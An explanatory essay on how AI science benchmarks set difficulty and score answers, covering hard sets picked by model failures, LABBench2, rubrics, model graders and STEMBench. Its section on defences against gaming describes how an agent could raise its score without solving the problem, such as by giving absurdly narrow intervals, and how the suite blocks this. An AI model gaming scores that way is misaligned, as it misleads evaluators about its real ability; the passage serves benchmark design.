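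Levels also show where a model starts to fail. Suppose a spectrum task has equal numbers of small, medium and large molecules. One model identifies 95% of the small molecules, 60% of the medium and 10% of the large, while another identifies 55% at every size. Both average 55%, but a chemist who works only with small molecules should choose the first. The second model's uniform score suggests errors unrelated to size, such as misreading the input.

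### Five ways to define difficulty

Several science suites define levels by the kind of thinking an item requires. Many borrow from Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals from remembering facts to evaluating and creating. *SciEval* (2023) has four such categories: basic knowledge, its application, calculation and research ability. The levels of *HiSciBench* (2025) run from scientific literacy to discovery, and the lowest level consists of 1,200 questions from SuperGPQA, an existing graduate-level collection.

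Feng and colleagues based their five levels on a Confucian text, the *Doctrine of the Mean*. The levels are memory, comprehension, reasoning, discernment (mostly judgements about safety) and application. Of the 70,203 questions, 56% are at the memory level and 6% at the application level.

The difficulty of a task seems to depend at least as much on its material as on its level. GPT-4o's biology scores in 2024 did not fall from each level to the next, as they would if the levels were steps of difficulty. At the memory level, it got 84% on questions about research papers but 34% on identifying a protein's properties. At the comprehension level, it got 99% on questions about textbook passages but only 17 out of 100 on extracting relations between drugs from a text. Its reasoning scores ranged from 24% to 58%, but one level higher it got about 86% on both protein toxicity and laboratory safety.

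Some of the difficulty also had little to do with reasoning. On one reasoning task, predicting how brightly a protein glows, GPT-4o's score rose from 52% to 79% after it saw three solved examples, probably because they showed it what the values in the question looked like.

*IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a suite on industrial engineering, also has levels for memory, comprehension, reasoning and application. It does not rank them by difficulty, because how hard an item is for a model depends on the specific knowledge it tests. This seems right. Such levels are useful categories of work, but a builder needs another way to tell which items are hard.

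One way to set difficulty is by human success rates, which GPQA used to choose its 198 Diamond questions. Both experts who checked a question had to answer it correctly, and most of the non-experts had to get it wrong. The results are easy to interpret, but paying specialists to take the test is expensive. People and models also find different questions hard. GPT-5, for instance, did far worse than people on the picture puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, and a question that most people get wrong may be easy for a model trained on the relevant paper.

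It is much cheaper for authors to judge difficulty themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* to build SciReas, which combines parts of ten existing benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SciKnowEval. They wanted only subtasks that require both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Two authors looked at 20 items from each candidate subtask and kept the subtask only if all 20 met both conditions. A third author repeated the work and agreed in 90.1% of cases. They kept 75 of the 111 candidates. From SciKnowEval, they started with tasks at the reasoning level and above but kept only the application tasks.

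The judgement applied to whole subtasks, so items within a subtask could still vary in difficulty. Li and colleagues found that a model could easily solve some of them if it recalled the right fact.

A builder can also use item response theory to estimate each item's difficulty from model results, as in the MMLU audit. This requires answers from many models, which a new suite doesn't have. The estimates are also circular if they come from the same models being compared. Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, avoided the circularity by splitting a pool of models in half and using each half to estimate difficulty for the other.

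The quickest way to set difficulty is to keep the questions that models get wrong. MMLU-Pro dropped questions that most of eight models had answered correctly. The programming test BigCodeBench-Hard keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved and that meet other criteria. This method reliably lowers scores but also distorts them.

### Hard questions chosen by models' failures

To make SDE-hard, Song and colleagues took the two questions that the leading models missed most in each of SDE's 43 scenarios, 86 in all. The leading models scored below 0.12, or about ten correct answers at most. Selecting questions this way would have produced low scores in any case, so the scores don't measure how far the models are from mastering science.

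In an invented example, three equally good models, A, B and C, take a test of 1,000 questions, of which 20 have a wrong answer key, 100 are hard and 880 are ordinary. Within each group, the models make mistakes independently. The builder makes a hard set from the questions that both A and B got wrong.

| Questions | Number | Each model's success rate | In the hard set | C's correct answers in the hard set |
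|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 20 | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Hard | 100 | 20% | 64 | 13 |
| Ordinary | 880 | 90% | 9 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 81.2% | 93 | 21 |

A and B score 0% on the hard set because the builder included only questions that both models got wrong. C has the same ability as A and B but scores 22%, so a reader would wrongly conclude that it is much better at hard problems. C gets 188 of the 1,000 questions wrong, but about 116 of those are missing from the hard set because A or B answered them correctly. If A's and B's mistakes were partly bad luck, both would also score higher on a second attempt without having improved.

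Wrong answer keys also concentrate in the hard set, because even a perfect model fails a question whose key is wrong. They affect 2% of the full test but 22% of the hard set, so no model can be expected to score above 78% on that set. Finding the faulty questions takes a separate check.

GPT-5 Pro may be in C's position on SDE-hard. This more expensive version of GPT-5 did considerably better than the other leading models and got nine questions right that all of them missed. Song and colleagues don't include it among the ten models they compare on the full suite, so they probably didn't use its results to choose the questions. Some of its lead may well be real, since it reasons for longer, but a fair comparison would need its score on all 1,125 questions. It also timed out on eight questions, which could change its score by up to nine points.

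"Hard" also means different things in different scenarios, because the two infrared spectrum questions come from a pool of five, while the two on classifying materials by safety come from 140. But taking two from every scenario protects against another fault of the method. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that keeping only a model's failures can remove from a test whole skills that the model already has. A hard set drawn from all of SDE's chemistry questions at once would probably have contained little retrosynthesis, which GPT-5 does well.

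Justin Li proved that when a panel of models selects questions and the same answers are then used for scoring, a model's own vote can never raise its score. The vote matters only when the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold, and the question is then kept only if the model fails it.

He measured the effect by replacing panel members with outside models. In a panel of eight, a member lost an average of 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU, where he applied MMLU-Pro's rule. The loss fell to 0.39 points in a BigCodeBench panel of 96 and to 1.03 in an MMLU panel of 64. But panel members from the same family added a further loss, which larger panels did not remove. Similarly, Phang and colleagues (2021) had found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that a language-understanding test built from one model's failures can be unfairly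 hard for other models that share its pretrained base.

In practice, the damage to rankings can be small. Four of the eight models used to select MMLU-Pro's questions belonged to Meta's Llama 2 family. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, models descended from Llama 2 fell behind others they had beaten on the full test. The order also changed among models not used for selection, but mostly among weak ones that scored close to the guessing rate on these questions. Among 595 pairs of models that scored at least 30%, only seven swapped places, no more than in random samples of the same size. None of today's leading models was used for selection, so the bias matters little when comparing them on MMLU-Pro. It matters much more for a new hard set whose builders publish the selecting models' scores beside those of other models.

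A builder who selects questions because models fail them can use one group of models to choose the questions and then rank a different, unrelated group. Checking the answer keys before publication matters more for such a set than for an ordinary test, because so many of the faulty questions end up in it.

### Obscure facts and long reasoning

An item can be hard because it depends on a fact that few sources mention, or because it takes many steps to get from familiar facts to the answer. A model that doesn't know the fact needs a reference work, while one that fails to work through the steps needs more time or better training in reasoning.

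To isolate reasoning, Li and colleagues used a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. The setting does not change the model's stored knowledge, so a model that fails an item at low effort and solves it at high effort probably needed more reasoning, not more knowledge. The researchers ran two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on the 15,567 items in SciReas at both low and high effort. SciReas-Pro consists of the 1,260 items that at least one model failed at low effort and solved at high effort.

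This method also relies on models' failures, but it requires a model to answer each item correctly at high effort, which excludes most items with wrong keys. An item with a wrong key can get in only if a model happens to give the same wrong answer at high effort and a different answer at low effort.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score by 3.0 points on SciReas and by 12.2 on SciReas-Pro. The larger gain is partly automatic, because Li and colleagues chose the SciReas-Pro items for this kind of gap and used models from the company that makes GPT-5 to select them. They therefore repeated the selection with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning turned off and on. High effort raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.8 points on SciReas and by 7.2 on the new selection, so the method apparently finds items on which reasoning helps models in general. Li and colleagues also examined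 a sample of 80 low-effort failures from SciReas-Pro and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge, although independent judges would have been more convincing.

However, SciReas-Pro is largely a test of multi-step calculation, since about 93% of its items contain numerical quantities, compared with 64% of SciReas items. Some items may also have been included by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. Counting the items that models solved at low effort but failed at high effort would roughly estimate how many.

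Comparing scores at the two settings can also distinguish tasks that look equally hard. At low effort, o3-mini scored 46.0% on SciBench's college science problems and 49.0% on SciKnowEval's application tasks. High effort raised these scores to 66.3% and 51.9%. Longer reasoning helped much more on the college problems than on the application tasks, which include designing proteins and laboratory procedures.

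To test the role of knowledge, Li and colleagues supplied facts with each question. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through the question, extracted general facts from its reasoning, and removed anything specific to the question. They then gave the facts to much smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.3% on GPQA alone and 47.2% with the facts. Versions that the team had trained to reason at length scored between 39.5% and 41.6% without the facts and up to 54.5% with them. Facts drawn from the small model's own reasoning made no difference, which suggests that the gain came from the content of the facts and not from a longer prompt.

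The result is an upper limit on how much a reference work could help, because knowing which facts are relevant is already part of solving the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and another of their experiments shows how much it may matter. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning did not noticeably increase its knowledge of the facts it used on GPQA. The original model scored 72.3% on a quiz about them, and the trained model scored 73.0%. Yet giving the original model facts from the trained model's reasoning raised its MMLU-Pro score from 59.0% to 63.7%. The training seems to have helped the model recall relevant facts it already had. An item that looks obscure may therefore depend on a fact that the model learned but fails to recall.

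### The same question at three levels in LABBench2

LABBench2 sets difficulty levels by keeping the question the same and changing what the model receives with it. It comes from Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI for research, and succeeds LAB-Bench, a 2024 suite of over 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) explains that LAB-Bench was made easier to suit the models of its time by offering answer options, putting DNA sequences directly in the prompt, and showing figures separately from their papers. Models have since come close to the maximum score or outperformed people on several parts of it, including questions about cloning (inserting a piece of DNA into another so that cells will copy it). LABBench2 has 1,912 items.

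| Task family | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | Find a research paper and answer from its full text | 168 |
| PatentQA and TrialQA | Do the same with a patent or clinical trial | 241 |
| SuppQA2 | Find information in a paper's supplementary files | 125 |
| SourceQuality | Explain why experts excluded a study from a review | 150 |
| FigQA2 | Answer from a figure, at three levels | 303 |
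| TableQA2 | Answer from a table, at three levels | 300 |
| DbQA2 | Look up records in biological databases | 86 |
| ProtocolQA2 | Find an error in a laboratory procedure | 125 |
| SeqQA2 | Analyse or design DNA and protein sequences | 400 |
| CloningQA | Plan a complete cloning experiment | 14 |

The figure and table families each have three levels. In the easiest, the model gets an image of the figure or table. In the next, it gets the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the right one. In the hardest, it gets only the question and has to find the paper too. Question writers had to make sure the answer appeared only in the figure, not in the paper's text. Otherwise, the second level could have been easier than the first.

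Scores fell at each step. Models read figures well when they received them as images, and tables even better, but did much worse when they had to find the paper themselves. For example, a model that scored 80%, 65% and 35% at the three levels would lose 15 points when it had to locate the figure in the paper and another 30 when it also had to find the paper. Its developer should then work on search before image reading, which a single score of 35% would not have shown.

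Some of the sequence and cloning tasks also have three levels: the sequence is in the prompt, in a file, or left for the model to retrieve. The order of difficulty was less predictable for these tasks. For SeqQA2, files were nearly as easy as sequences in the prompt. For CloningQA, where sequences often exceed 3,000 DNA letters, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files when they had tools. All the models did very badly when they had to retrieve the sequence.

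Laurent and colleagues found that the same models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on matching question families in LAB-Bench. One goal of the new suite was to be harder, according to its announcement (Laurent, 2026). The drop has several possible causes, because the builders removed the answer options, wrote mostly new questions, chose longer laboratory procedures and included more specialised databases. Removing the options can account for a good part of it. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 70%, but only 60% on open questions. The drop therefore shows that LABBench2 is harder, but comparing the three versions of each figure question shows much more precisely why.

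Laurent and colleagues also tested the models with and without web search and the ability to run code. Search helped most with finding papers, patents and clinical trials. Scores on questions about supplementary files also rose but stayed well below those for the main text of papers, perhaps because the files come in so many formats. Database questions remained among the hardest even with tools. The team chose 43 databases for these questions, partly by analysing which ones 1,000 recent biology preprints used. Running code raised scores on sequence and cloning tasks and brought the models' scores closer together.

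Items at the same level still vary in difficulty. SeqQA2 has 20 kinds of problem with 20 items each. Models did worst at finding or changing a particular stretch of a sequence, such as when designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. They did better at judging a sequence as a whole. CloningQA has only 14 items, so one answer moves its score by about seven percentage points.

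The models in these tests date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may well find papers and sequences more reliably. A low score at one level can also come from the test setup. GPT-5.2 Pro did badly on sequence tasks with files because OpenAI's interface did not accept the necessary file types, so its score at that level is a poor measure of its ability in biology.

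## Scoring the answers

LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions partly because a program can easily mark them. When Laurent and colleagues removed most of the answer options for LABBench2, they needed other ways to mark DNA sequences, laboratory plans and written explanations. Builders of science suites mostly compare answers with a key, run a program that tests whether they work, mark them against a rubric, or measure them with the metric researchers in the field use for their own methods. Each type of scoring produces its own errors, and the prompt and tools given to a model can change its score under any of them.

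### Answer keys

Guessing inflates multiple-choice scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among n options on the rest, its expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k) / n

which gives k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

If a model guesses blindly whenever it does not know the answer, a score of 40% on four-option questions corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers. But a model that is never sure of an answer and can always rule out two of the four options would score 50% on average, and the correction for guessing would credit it with knowing a third of the answers.

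Details unrelated to science can also affect which letter counts as the model's answer. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing the order of the options on tests such as MMLU, or the method of reading off the model's choice, moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking. The models tested were from early 2024, so the effect may be smaller now.

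When a question has no multiple-choice options, the scoring program has to accept every correct way of writing the answer. Chemists often write molecules as text strings called SMILES, in which both CCO and OCC mean ethanol. A program that only compares characters would mark OCC wrong if the reference answer were CCO, so it should first convert both strings to a standard form. For numerical answers, the builder has to decide how much error to allow.

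*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) combines several answer formats in one benchmark. In its 405 questions, models predict the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments come from papers published after March 2025, so that the results were unlikely to be in the models' training data. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, 32% are free-form and 28% are numerical. A numerical answer counts as correct if it falls within a range that experts chose.

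These ranges differ a lot in strictness. For the drift of an optical component, the range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, which is 10% either side of the middle value because the source paper gave no margin of error. For a time constant in a light-sensitive electrode, the range is 0.0022 seconds plus or minus 0.002, so answers of 0.0003 and 0.0040 seconds would both count as correct, although the second is about 13 times the first.

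Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and human experts got about 20%. A model that guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and got every other question wrong would score 10% to 13% overall, so a score of 14% is weak evidence that a model can predict the results of experiments.

Models generally did best on multiple-choice questions, worse on free-answer questions and worst on numerical ones. The three groups contain different questions, so the numerical ones could have been harder. To isolate the effect of format, Sehwag and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions without their options and tested the models again. Accuracy fell in nearly all model families, by different amounts for different models, so format can change how models rank as well as their scores.

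Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising a correct prediction than at producing one. That is plausible, but two other changes would also have lowered the scores. Without options to choose from, a model that knows nothing can no longer score 25% to 33% by guessing. The marking also changed, because a language model had to judge the free-text answers.

Models can also guess the answers to some free-response questions. One question is what X-ray measurements will reveal about palladium oxide's role as the catalyst in a reaction that releases hydrogen. A correct answer only has to say that the oxide plays no direct role, so a model that guesses between yes and no has roughly an even chance of being right.

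### Programs that test whether an answer works

Some questions have too many right answers to list in an answer key. PCR, a standard laboratory reaction, makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, and the biologist has to design two primers, one for each end. If a primer can start at any of 50 positions on its side and be 18 to 25 letters long, there are 400 possible primers on each side and 160,000 possible pairs. Many of those pairs would work, so a key that lists only one would mark almost every good design wrong.

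For such tasks, Laurent and colleagues wrote verifier functions, programs that check whether an answer works, whatever form it takes. For primer design, the program runs a simulated PCR with the model's two primers. Such a simulation finds where each primer matches the DNA to be copied, checks that the two lie on opposite strands and point towards each other, and works out which stretch the reaction would copy. The answer is right if that is the stretch specified in the question.

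LABBench2's cloning items require the model to plan a whole experiment. The model lists the DNA pieces, enzymes and steps in a simple formal language, and a program then checks the individual components and simulates the plan from beginning to end.

A verifier can score answers wrongly if its rules are too loose or too strict. Two primers can match the DNA and still fail in the laboratory because they stick to each other or also bind elsewhere in the genome. A verifier that checks only the predicted copy will accept them. One whose rules are too strict will reject an unusual design that would have worked. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the reliability of the verifiers. A builder can test a verifier before using it by running it on designs known to have worked or failed in a laboratory.

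Verifiers also work only when a program can compute the result. They suit sequences, molecules, code and engineering designs, but they cannot determine whether an explanation of a surprising experiment is sound.

### Rubrics

In LifeSciBench, the grader decides whether the response meets each criterion in the rubric. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, and the pass mark is 70%. The 750 items have 19,020 criteria in total, about 25 each. Under Liu and colleagues' published guidelines, each criterion should cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and a grader should be able to judge it from the response alone.

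The item on cervical cancer tissue shows how much a score depends on the way points are allocated. The prompt asks for four clusters, one or two recommended treatments, and four statistics on each recommended target, such as how common it is in the tumour. The paper lists 6 points for the statistics on one target. If the statistics on each of the others are worth the same, the points are roughly as follows.

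| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifying the clusters correctly | 30 |
| Naming five possible targets, 3 points each | 15 |
| Statistics for the five targets, 6 points each | 30 |
| Recommending two targets and the matching drugs | 22 |
| Remarking that another class of drug may work poorly | 3 |

A response that follows the prompt exactly and makes no mistakes covers two targets and earns 30 + 6 + 12 + 22 = 70 points, which is only just a pass. A response that names all five targets and adds the remark about the other drugs, but leaves out every statistic the prompt asked for, also earns 70. Reviewers checked that the rubrics rewarded only what the questions requested, but they seem to have missed the problem with this one. A rubric score can also depend on how much a model writes, since a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria the prompt doesn't mention.

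Partial credit causes a different problem when an answer has to work as a whole. Another LifeSciBench item asks for a plan to join three pieces of DNA in a fixed order and insert them into a larger one. The pieces join only if their four-letter ends match. The prompt fixes details such as the length of the primers, so the rubric can list the exact correct sequences. A plan with one wrong end in a primer loses 6 of the 100 points. If that were its only mistake, it would score 94 and pass, although the pieces would not join. An end-to-end simulation like the one in LABBench2 would reject it.

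The mean score and the pass rate therefore measure different things. If a model earns 60% of the points on every attempt, its mean score is 0.60 and its pass rate is zero. If it alternates between 100% and 20%, its mean is also 0.60, but it passes half the time. In the same way, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on 109 items that it rarely passed. Liu and colleagues suggest that its answers were scientifically plausible but missed a constraint, used the wrong evidence or left a calculation incomplete. Such answers could still help a scientist who checks and finishes the model's work, but not one who wants to use them directly. With a pass mark of 50% instead of 70%, many of these answers would have passed.

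### Checking a model grader against experts

Grading one set of LifeSciBench answers takes 19,020 separate judgements, and every model and every repeated attempt produces a new set to grade. Few builders can pay experts to do this, so they use a model grader, a language model that grades other models' answers. It receives the question, the rubric, often a reference answer, and the response. A model grader may accept a fluent answer that an expert would reject, or miss a correct point that is worded unusually.

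To validate a grader, builders select responses from several models, across tasks and levels of quality. Independent experts mark them with the same rubric, without seeing the grader's marks. Ideally, two experts mark some of the same responses separately, because a grader can hardly be expected to agree with experts more than they agree with each other. The builders should then compare the grader's marks with the experts' on responses they did not use to improve the grader.

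The measure of agreement matters. A grader that always gives 10 points too many has a perfect correlation with the experts. Totals can agree because errors on single items cancel out. Simple percentage agreement looks high when most answers get the same mark, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If an expert and a grader each accept 80% of criteria, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If their observed agreement is 84%, κ is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5.

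Published evidence of this kind varies a lot between suites. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long expert documents such as clinical notes and legal summaries, includes such a check.

| Suite | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceArena | Two Gemini models against olympiad medallists, on exam totals | Within 1 point for every model and exam |
| ScienceArena | The same two Gemini models against each other, on 525 marked answers | Correlation 0.907; average difference 9.3% of the points |
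| ExpertLongBench | GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | κ from 0.81 to 0.89 on four tasks |
| SciPredict | Gemini 3 Pro against GPT-5.2, on accuracy | No statistically significant difference |
| LifeSciBench | Automated grader against independent experts | No figures in the paper |

ScienceArena has the strongest evidence because it compares the grader with people. Zhao and colleagues had two gold medallists in each subject mark five models' answers to the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads, which are out of 30 and 60 points. The grader's totals were impressively close to the medallists', within one point. The two differed by much more on single answers, so some of the differences must cancel out in the totals. The medallists marked together, so there is no figure for how much two experts would have differed if they had marked separately.

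Zhao and colleagues reached this agreement only after they gave the grader the experts' explanations, required a separate mark for each part, and added rules for known problem cases. They seem to have made these changes using the same answers on which they report agreement, so agreement on new answers may be lower.

Gemini 3.5 Flash graded the 2026 exams and was also one of the models tested, so it might have favoured answers that resembled its own. Yet it gave GPT-5.5 the highest average, 93.3%, and itself 89.5%, so any such bias wasn't strong enough to put it first. In another check, six graders each marked the same answers three times. Depending on the grader, all three marks were identical for 90% to 97% of the items. The graders were therefore consistent, but they could still have repeated the same mistakes.

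The checks in ExpertLongBench and SciPredict mostly compare one model with another. Two models that misread a rubric in the same way will still agree, so these figures are much weaker evidence of accuracy. Ruan and colleagues also had people check an earlier step in their method, in which a model extracts from a text the information relevant to each checklist item. On two tasks, more than 90% of this information was faithful and complete. Another model then compares the extracted information with an expert's version. This comparison is essential because a grader that checked only whether each topic was present would have given much higher scores. The tested models wrote something on more than 67% of the required points, but the best model's average score, which also requires the content to match the expert's, was only 26.8%.

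Liu and colleagues describe a suitable study for LifeSciBench, in which independent experts marked a sample of responses and the team compared their marks with the automated ones by correlation, average error and agreement on passes. But the paper reports none of these results, so readers cannot tell how reliable the pass rates are, or whether the grader scores OpenAI's own models differently from the rest. Small errors matter most near the pass mark, where a grader that marks 2 points too low turns a score of 71% into a failure.

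### Measuring answers as the field does

Many research problems have no correct answer to put in a key or rubric, so researchers rank competing methods by a number called a figure of merit. For example, particle physicists who want to identify the debris of top quarks fix the share of real top quarks that a method must keep, then compare how much of the unwanted background each method rejects. Better methods score higher, but no score counts as solving the problem.

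*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEMBench, a set of twelve problems, four in particle physics, three in astrophysics and five in neuroscience. Each problem uses a figure of merit from its own field, converted to a score between 0 and 1. An agent receives a description and up to 12 gigabytes of data, and has one hour to produce a solution without internet access. The grader then tests the solution on data that the agent never saw, which can expose faults that a grader who only reads the answer would miss. For instance, one problem asks for a method that recognises autism from brain scans, and the test scans all come from hospitals that are not in the training data, so a method that had learned the quirks of particular scanners would do badly.

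Each problem has two anchors, which are reference scores that the team measured by running its own code. The lower anchor, b, is the score of a solution that uses no knowledge of the field. The upper anchor, e, is the score of a published expert method that the team reproduced. The difference between them is the headroom:

h = e − b

A raw score μ can then be converted to a normalised score, (μ − b) / h, with results below 0 set to 0 and those above 1 set to 1.

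In one neuroscience problem, the agent sees the spontaneous activity of a simulated brain network and must predict how a stimulus will change it. The naive solution, which predicts no change, sets the lower anchor b at 0.100. The expert solution scores e = 0.715, so h is 0.615. Claude Opus 5, the best model on this problem, averaged 0.31 over three runs. Its normalised score is (0.31 − 0.100) / 0.615, or 0.34, which is about a third of the distance from the naive solution to the expert one.

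The same model had a higher raw score, 0.48, on a problem about measuring the strength of a Higgs boson signal. Its normalised score there is only 0.28 (0.08 / 0.287), because b is 0.400 and e is 0.687.

Avanesyan and colleagues nevertheless publish raw scores beside both anchors and don't use the normalised score as their main result. Normalising magnifies small differences in the raw score when the headroom is narrow. An extra 0.05 adds 0.08 to the normalised score on the stimulus problem, but 0.23 on a search for unknown particles where h is only 0.218. Capping the score at 1 also loses information. On that search, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.25 and GLM 5.2 scored 0.32, but both would get a normalised score of 1 because they are above the expert anchor of 0.221.

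### Defences against gaming

An agent trying to maximise its score may find ways to raise it without solving the problem. STEMBench keeps the correct answers outside the agent's working environment, and its pre-submission check reports missing or badly formatted files but never the score. Some scoring rules also close specific loopholes.

In the Higgs problem, the agent must give an interval that should contain the true value. The scoring rule rewards narrow intervals because they are more useful, but it also heavily penalises an agent whose intervals contain the true value too rarely. Without this penalty, an agent could score well by giving absurdly narrow intervals.

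In two astrophysics problems, the agent must infer the magnetic field and ten other properties of the Sun's atmosphere from the polarisation of its light. Very different conditions can produce almost the same light. For example, a weak field that fills the whole area in view can look much like a strong field that fills part of it. An agent could therefore reproduce the light perfectly but get the properties wrong. The score includes the term √(R × F), where R measures how well the agent recovered the true properties and F measures how well its solution reproduces the light. If F is 1 but R is 0.04, this term is 0.2, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.52.

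Composite scores are also limited so that no single part can reach an extreme value. The team wrote its expert solutions without looking at the scoring code, to avoid tuning them to its quirks.

A round of tests revealed a flaw in the first version of the suite. One neuroscience problem combined three tasks in a single weighted score: identifying which type of model had generated some brain activity, predicting the response to a stimulus, and recovering the model's hidden parameters. A high score on one task could hide a failure on another, so the team split the problem into three. In the new results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00, 0.24 and 0.18 on these tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.00, 0.31 and 0.42. With equal weights, the combined scores would have been 0.47 for Gemini and 0.24 for Opus, hiding Opus's better results on two of the three tasks.

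### Winning five problems and leading no field

Avanesyan and colleagues ran each of eight models three times on every problem. The table shows the anchors and the average raw scores for three of the models.

| Problem | b | e | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New particles in unlabelled collisions | 0.327 | 0.912 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Strength of a Higgs signal | 0.400 | 0.687 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
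| Recognising top quarks | 0.063 | 0.884 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Unknown particles, from background data only | 0.003 | 0.221 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| **Particle physics, mean** | | | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Solar atmosphere, simulated data | 0.009 | 0.624 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Solar atmosphere, real data | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Classifying supernovae | 0.421 | 0.849 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
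| **Astrophysics, mean** | | | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Recognising autism from brain scans | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Identifying a type of brain model | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Predicting the response to a stimulus | 0.100 | 0.715 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Recovering a brain model's parameters | 0.125 | 0.515 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Inferring brain activity from blood flow | 0.012 | 0.353 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
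| **Neuroscience, mean** | | | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The number of problems a model wins does not show how far behind it is on the others. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the eight models on five problems (the Higgs signal, top quarks, supernovae, the response to a stimulus and the parameters) but led none of the three fields. In particle physics, it beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.09 on the Higgs signal and 0.05 on top quarks, but it was 0.30 behind on the search for new particles, which outweighed both wins. Gemini 3.1 Pro also won five problems, and it led two fields.

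Raw scores on different problems have different ranges, so averaging them gives some problems more influence than others. For example, Gemini's perfect score on identifying brain models contributes 0.20 of its neuroscience mean of 0.32. Claude Opus 5 leads no field on raw scores, and normalising them would not change this. In neuroscience, it would have 0.22 against Gemini's 0.38.

At least one model's average beat the expert anchor on seven of the twelve problems. This is a strong result for one hour's work, but the anchor is one published method that the team reproduced, not the best an expert could do. On the other five problems, every model's average was below the anchor. The gap was especially wide on the stimulus problem, where the best average was closer to the naive solution than to the expert one.

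A score of zero is hard to interpret. Of the 288 runs, 88 scored exactly zero. Fifteen of these had produced a valid official submission, 17 had not, and the records don't show whether the other 56 had. A model with an average of 0.00 may therefore have chosen a poor method or failed to hand in its work properly, and these failures have different remedies.

Avanesyan and colleagues haven't yet checked whether their scores match expert opinion. They plan to have specialists rank solutions of varying quality without seeing the automatic scores, and want the rankings to match the scores on at least 90% of pairs. The figures of merit come from established practice, which is a good reason to trust them, but the team added its own rules for combining and limiting the parts, and those rules most need checking.

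### The test setup is part of the score

A published score depends on the prompt, the tools and the time limit as well as the model. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper on engineering benchmarks, measured how much this matters by rerunning four tests, including MMLU and MatSciBench, a test on materials science. Changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the same kind of change could raise accuracy on one type of task and lower it on another. Removing tools cut the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on MatSciBench from 74% to 38%.

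Both MatSciBench figures are correct. The 74% is relevant to a materials scientist whose software gives the model tools, and the 38% to one who uses a plain chat window. A table that compares one model with tools and another without them would mostly reflect the difference in setup.

The way a long question is presented can change which model scores higher. Zhao and colleagues gave four models the same olympiad exams, either as whole multi-part problems or one part at a time, with the model's earlier answers still in view. Scores were higher with separate parts in all 16 comparisons, but the gains were uneven. On the 2025 chemistry olympiad, GPT-5.5 led with whole problems, scoring 33.52 points out of 60 to Claude Opus 4.7's 31.15. With separate parts, GPT-5.5 rose only to 33.98, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 41.68, above the gold medal threshold of 36.6. Some of this could be chance, since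 Opus 4.7's total on the 2026 chemistry exam varied by almost five points between repeated runs, but a ten-point gain is probably too large for chance alone.

Time limits have a similar effect on agents. In STEMBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the one-hour limit in 15 of its 36 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in only two. The limit includes server delays, so a model can lose points because its provider is slow. In an earlier pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.27 over the twelve problems at low reasoning effort and 0.48 at both medium and high effort. With high effort and a longer time limit, its score for recognising top quarks rose from 0.84 to 0.94. The longer runs also used a different connection to the model, so Avanesyan and colleagues don't attribute the whole gain to the extra time.

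In SciPredict, adding background facts chosen by experts to the prompt raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. Accuracy usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes first. Sehwag and colleagues also switched off web search, because a model could otherwise have found the paper that reported the result.

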